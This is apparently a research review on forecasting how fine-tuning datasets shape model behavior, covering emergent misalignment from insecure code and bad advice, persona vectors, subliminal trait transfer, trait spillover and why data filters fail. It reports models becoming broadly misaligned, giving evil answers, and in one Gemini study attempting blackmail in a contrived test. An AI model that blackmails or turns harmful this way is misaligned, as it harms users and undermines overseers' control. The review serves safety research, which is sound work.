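In linear regression, a training example's coefficient in the learned weights depends on the other examples. In the invented regression, the example with both cues has a coefficient of 0.1 when it is alone. Adding the example with only the task cue raises that coefficient to 1 and gives the new example a coefficient of −1. Training on each example separately would produce outputs of 0.1 and 0 for the context cue, while training on both produces an output of 1. A data filter that scores each example separately would miss most of this effect, although the dot products for the whole dataset contain the information needed to detect it.

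It is uncertain how often contrasting examples matter in practice. Clarke and colleagues trained small models on purpose-built data, almost always with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. Some examples also have strong effects on their own. Training on risky financial advice alone made a model broadly misaligned, and adding ordinary examples under other prompts mainly confined the misalignment to the prompt used with the advice.

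The same response can have different effects depending on its prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the unwanted trait became much more common in ordinary use when they put responses with the trait under ordinary prompts, but hardly changed when they put clean responses under the inoculation prompt. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean therefore does less damage by inoculating it.

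## Predicting fine-tuned behavior from the data before training

A developer can find out how a dataset changes a model's behavior by fine-tuning the model on it and testing the result, but this takes time and can miss behavior that the tests don't cover. Researchers have therefore tried to predict these changes from the data and the original model. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which surprised even its discoverers.

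In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Turner and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In one medical example, the assistant tells a user that they can't donate blood for six months after starting to exercise.

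The severity of emergent misalignment depends on the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100 after fine-tuning. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, favored the explanation that fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that the original model represents much like the training data.

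### Distance from the training data

To measure this similarity, Li and colleagues run the original model on every training prompt and record its hidden state at the last token. The average of these hidden states is the center of the training data. The distance of a new prompt is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its hidden state and this center. GPT-5.4 rates how evil the fine-tuned model's response to each prompt is, from 0 to 100.

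The tests covered 12 combinations of model and dataset and used 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which had drawn an evil answer from a small model instructed to be evil. The average Spearman rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the evilness of its answer was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already getting noticeably more evil answers than the distant ones.

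The linear model on pretrained features predicts that if every training example pushes the output in the same direction by about the same amount, the change on a new prompt is roughly proportional to the dot product of the prompt's features with the center of the training examples' features.

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 from group averages. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of at most 20, which removes most of the scatter between individual prompts. If the trend is linear and the scatter is independent, a correlation of −0.73 between averages of 20 prompts corresponds to about −0.23 for single prompts. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variance between prompts. It can rank broad kinds of prompts, but it predicts poorly for any particular one.

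The reported figure also comes from the best layer in each setting, and finding that layer requires scores from the fine-tuned model. The correlation was negative across many layers, so picking the best one exaggerates the relationship but does not create it. With Euclidean distance instead of the cosine, the correlation changed sign for one Gemma model trained on insecure code, because its hidden states varied widely in length.

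The judge's ratings correlated at 0.60 with human ratings of 200 responses. Random errors of this size would normally weaken the measured relationship, but errors that depend on the type of prompt could strengthen it.

The open-endedness of some prompts may also explain part of the result, but it cannot explain all of it. A request for advice allows more responses, including harmful ones, than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts did lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure open-endedness. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code, yet in four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evilness was still between −0.64 and −0.86 on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

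Li and colleagues also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same wrong answers, and insecure code as a conversation about programming. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions in every comparison, by 52.5% on average. A filter that scored only the content of the answers would rate both versions equally harmful.

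Distance did not predict the effects of smaller changes to the test prompts. Appending a few random tokens to a question barely alters its meaning, but it shifted the average evilness of the answers by 50 points or more between versions. In the three models tested, the correlation between distance and these shifts was at most 0.12 in absolute value. A regression on the original model's hidden states did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it required evilness scores from the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues similarly explained 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment scores from hidden states recorded before fine-tuning, but also needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the regression. These results show that the original model's representations contain relevant information, but they do not provide a way to extract it before training.

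Distance also ignores what the examples teach. In the invented regression with a task cue of size 3 and a context cue of size 1, it gives the right ranking when every example shows the behavior and the wrong one after a contrasting example is added:

| Training examples | Cue tested alone | Distance from the center | Learned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, target 1 | Task | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| | Context | 0.68 | 0.1 |
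| Both cues, target 1; task cue alone, target 0 | Task | 0.01 | 0 |
| | Context | 0.84 | 1 |

The contrasting example moves the center closer to the task cue, even though it teaches the model that the task cue alone should not produce the behavior. Computing the center from only the examples that show the behavior would not help, because the distances would be the same as in the first two rows. Distance can therefore predict how far a behavior spreads when every training example shows it, but not which of two cues the behavior will depend on.

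### Directions for particular traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors, which *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, discard responses that show neither convincingly, and average the hidden states separately for the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Adding it to the hidden states during generation strengthens the trait.

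The vector can be computed without fine-tuning, so a developer can measure how far a candidate dataset points along it before training. The linear approximation suggests comparing the training responses with the model's own responses to the same prompts, because the model can learn only from the difference between them. Warm replies to distressed users may lie far along a direction for warmth, but if the model already answers just as warmly, training on them should have little effect on its warmth.

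The directions appear to be stable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and these early vectors still worked on the finished chat model. It is less clear how well the directions predict a dataset's effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* finds that a dataset's projections onto directions for values correlate with how those values change after training. But ordinary text embeddings also worked surprisingly well on broad datasets, and the overall results were, in the paper's words, "somewhat inconclusive".

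A developer who uses trait directions must also decide how many there are. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that different harmful datasets move a model along nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found similar agreement between advice datasets, with an average cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions in one OLMo model, but the average cosine was −0.04 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code.

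They then removed each direction from the hidden states of the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. At least in this model, it is therefore not safe to rely on a single direction to screen datasets of different forms.

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. In models instructed to be evil, the average correlation between distance and evilness was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But that average includes −0.66 for an OLMo model and +0.69 for a Gemma model. The result shows that prompting and fine-tuning spread harmful behavior differently, but fine-tuning could still activate a persona more strongly in some contexts than in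 others.

Like distance, a trait direction doesn't show which cue the model will learn to rely on. Two datasets with equally sycophantic responses can have the same average projection, even if one contains them in every context and the other only for users named Michael. The developer must also think of the trait before testing for it.

### Simulating a dataset without training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast a dataset's effect by adding its average representation to the original model. They compute the average hidden state h of the training examples at the last token in each layer. While the original model answers a test question, they replace its hidden state a with

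a + αh,

where the number α sets the strength of the change. The model's parameters stay the same.

Their datasets looked harmless but passed on preferences through subliminal learning. Neither keyword searches nor a language model that read the examples detected the preferences. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named the target as a favorite was as follows:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
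|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the United Kingdom. It was in the right direction for Reagan but missed most of the increase, and it was in the wrong direction for New York City. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the predicted preference for pandas was 23.2%, but fine-tuning produced 63.4%.

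Forecasting took about a tenth to a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning. For pandas in Qwen3-14B, it took 449 seconds instead of 2,519. But Wang and colleagues chose the best result from values of α between 0 and 8, and it is unclear how a developer would choose α without a fine-tuned model to compare with. Increasing α does not fix forecasts that are too low, because the model began to write nonsense when α reached about 3.

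The calculation also leaves out the length of training and the learning rate, both of which affect how strongly a model learns a preference. Because it reduces the whole dataset to one average per layer, it cannot represent a contrast between examples. If a dataset mixes number lists for Michael with lists for other users, for example, the average does not show which group contains the trait. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* concludes that no method yet reliably predicts which traits will transfer through subliminal learning.

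### From one domain to another

More accurate forecasts are possible once fine-tuning has taken place and the developer knows how strongly the model learned the behavior in the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behavior in others, such as home repair. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the number of epochs and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to

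Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0 and 90% into about 1.28. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, for example, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% in the training domain correspond to about 10%, 31% and 61% in the new one.

The same line fitted several model families. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it without one model to predict that model's results, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) One exception was OLMo-3, which had a slope of 0.16 with extreme sports as the training domain and medicine as the new domain, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

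The linear approximation could explain the straight lines. Suppose a response is unsafe whenever a hidden score plus standard normal noise exceeds zero, so that Φ⁻¹ of the unsafe rate equals the score. If different training settings move the parameters different distances in the same direction, the scores in both domains change in proportion to that distance. Plotting one score against the other gives a line whose slope is the ratio of the two changes. A higher learning rate moves the model farther along the line without changing the slope. This argument does not explain why different model families share a line.

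Training only some of the layers changes the direction of movement, so it can change the slope. For medicine and home repair, Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 when training only the first three layers and 0.37 when training only the last three. LoRA and weight decay had much smaller effects. Choosing which layers to train is therefore a better way than adding regularization to limit how far unsafe behavior spreads for a given rate in the training domain. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference because the behavior spread almost fully either way.

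These lines help estimate rates in domains that are expensive to test, but they require earlier fine-tuned models for calibration and a measurement from the new model. They also cover only behaviors the developer has already identified. If a model has learned to be unsafe only when a prompt contains a shortcut cue, a line fitted to ordinary prompts in both domains may not reveal it.

### Spillover between traits

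Training a model on one trait can also change others, and it is hard to guess which ones. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model trained to prefer coastal American sports teams to become more liberal and one trained to prefer Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models gave political answers very different from the original model's, but their answers were usually similar to each other and had no clear political lean.

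Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested such forecasts systematically. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, and fine-tuned three models to show each trait using 50 examples. They then measured how all the other traits changed. A typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait. They scored each forecasting method by the Spearman correlation between its forecasts and the measured changes:

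| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the effects of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, under various instructions | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts about itself | 0.23 |
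| Assuming that two traits affect each other equally | 0.18 |

The most accurate forecast requires fine-tuning, though a developer could fine-tune a smaller model instead. Instructing the same model to show the trait was nearly as accurate and requires no training. Giving eight examples of the trait in the prompt worked well for a base model (0.67) but poorly for its chat version (0.16). Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the variation that no method predicted may be chance differences between runs.

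Some side effects were the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring toward users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Some changes occurred regardless of which trait the researchers targeted. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and in Qwen3.5-9B it moved the model back toward its base version. Developers would be wrong to attribute these changes to the content of the dataset.

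Spillover also depends on connections already present in the starting model. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* creates such a connection on purpose by freezing a LoRA adapter that makes a model broadly misaligned, then training the model underneath to love owls while the adapter is active. Later fine-tuning on various harmful datasets brings out the misalignment along with a love of owls that could not be predicted from those datasets alone. The same method can weaken the connection between narrow harmful data and broad misalignment.

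All the methods in the table start from a named trait that fine-tuning succeeded in teaching. When a shortcut is possible, the trait or rule the model will learn is unknown, and side effects cannot be forecast until it is known.

### When removing examples does not remove the behavior

If a forecasting method identifies the examples that teach a behavior, removing those examples should weaken the behavior. Rosser and Lee tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* with seven behaviors that OLMo 3 acquires in supervised fine-tuning, including using bold text, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by how much each was likely to contribute to each behavior, using a language model as judge, classifiers on hidden states, and methods based on activations or gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25%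 and trained again.

For most behaviors, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing 10% did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data did not make bold text rarer either. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests, which did become less frequent.

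The ranking methods were not simply broken. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then had each method remove half of the mixture:

| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
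| Classifier on hidden states | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Removing half of the risky advice at random had a modest effect, so a filter has to find nearly all of it or the most influential part. In the control, the harmful examples were also easy to distinguish from the rest. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the ordinary behaviors, which suggests that they were already part of an assistant persona in the starting model and that almost any assistant data would elicit them. Rosser and Lee used a shortened version of the fine-tuning with about 1% of the data, so the full process might teach some behaviors more directly.

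Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) found that replacing answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data can succeed when removing them fails. It follows up on *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior to pretraining and SFT rather than later stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data, with answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the models that originally wrote OLMo's answers. Training on Gemini's answers made the model doubt that the year was 2026 and attempt blackmail in a contrived test. Training on the original OLMo answers did not produce either trait to the same extent.

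They then mixed the two sets of answers. In a dataset of Gemini answers, they switched to OLMo answers on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and the doubts about the year disappeared. Dropping those 734 prompts had almost no effect. In a dataset of OLMo answers, using Gemini answers on the same prompts was enough to produce the doubts. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

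A small regression reproduces the pattern. Let an ordinary prompt be (2, 0) and a prompt about dates (2, 1), with a target of 1 for Gemini's manner of answering and 0 for OLMo's. The minimum-norm solution gives the following outputs:

| Ordinary prompts | Prompts about dates | Learned output on a prompt about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Gemini answers | 1 |
| Gemini answers | dropped | 1 |
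| Gemini answers | OLMo answers | 0 |
| OLMo answers | dropped | 0 |
| OLMo answers | Gemini answers | 1 |

With the prompts about dates removed, nothing in the data determines the output on them, and the model extends what it learned from the ordinary prompts. Including such a prompt with an OLMo answer prevents this by giving the model a contrasting example. Google DeepMind also suspects that related behavior determines the output after filtering, but its researchers could not tell whether the cause was a persona or simple generalization from milder examples.

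Using Gemini answers on just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, those where one of the two answers was a refusal, was also enough to increase blackmail. The researchers could not have identified these prompts in advance from any of the seven hypotheses they considered.

### Which of two cues a model follows

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a report from Redwood Research, tests whether a model learns an intended feature or a shortcut. It fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two classes that differ in two features at once. In one case, the classes were Spanish passages with code and English passages without code. Testing the model on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code showed that it had learned to sort by language.

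The study ran 1,326 such contests among 37 features, pairing each two features in both possible ways. It assigned each feature one number, its strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature rather than the other. When a pair was left out of the fit, the feature with the higher fitted strength won 92.4% of the time.

The linear theory explains why one number per feature might be enough. Suppose the two versions of one feature shift the hidden state by u or −u, and those of the other by v or −v. The training classes are then at u + v and −(u + v), and the first gradient step moves the weights along u + v. On a held-out passage at u − v, the output is proportional to

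(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The strength of a feature is thus the squared size of the shift it causes, which a developer can measure before training. The size of the shift predicted strength well for linear classifiers on the model's hidden states. For fine-tuning, shifts averaged over the whole passage predicted strength less well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.85 for shifts at the final token, where the model is about to answer.

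The formula also implies that reversing the pairing should not matter. If the training classes are at u − v and −(u − v), the output on u + v is again proportional to |u|² − |v|², even when u and v are not perpendicular. The linear classifiers mostly behaved this way, but fine-tuning sometimes did not. The fine-tuned model learned the mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned the confidence when the pairing was reversed. A single strength for each feature cannot predict this, and the author could not find what determines when it happens.

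Strong features included the language of the text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn a difference in style between its two sets of examples instead. Naming the intended feature in the training prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward that feature, though at this model size this worked less well for difficult features such as lying.

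This method comes much closer than the others to forecasting shortcut learning, but it applies only to classifiers trained on two perfectly correlated features that the developer has already listed. The 92.4% figure also relies on strengths from many other fine-tuning runs with the same features. For a new feature, only the shift in the hidden states is available before training. The author thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is correct at about 80%.
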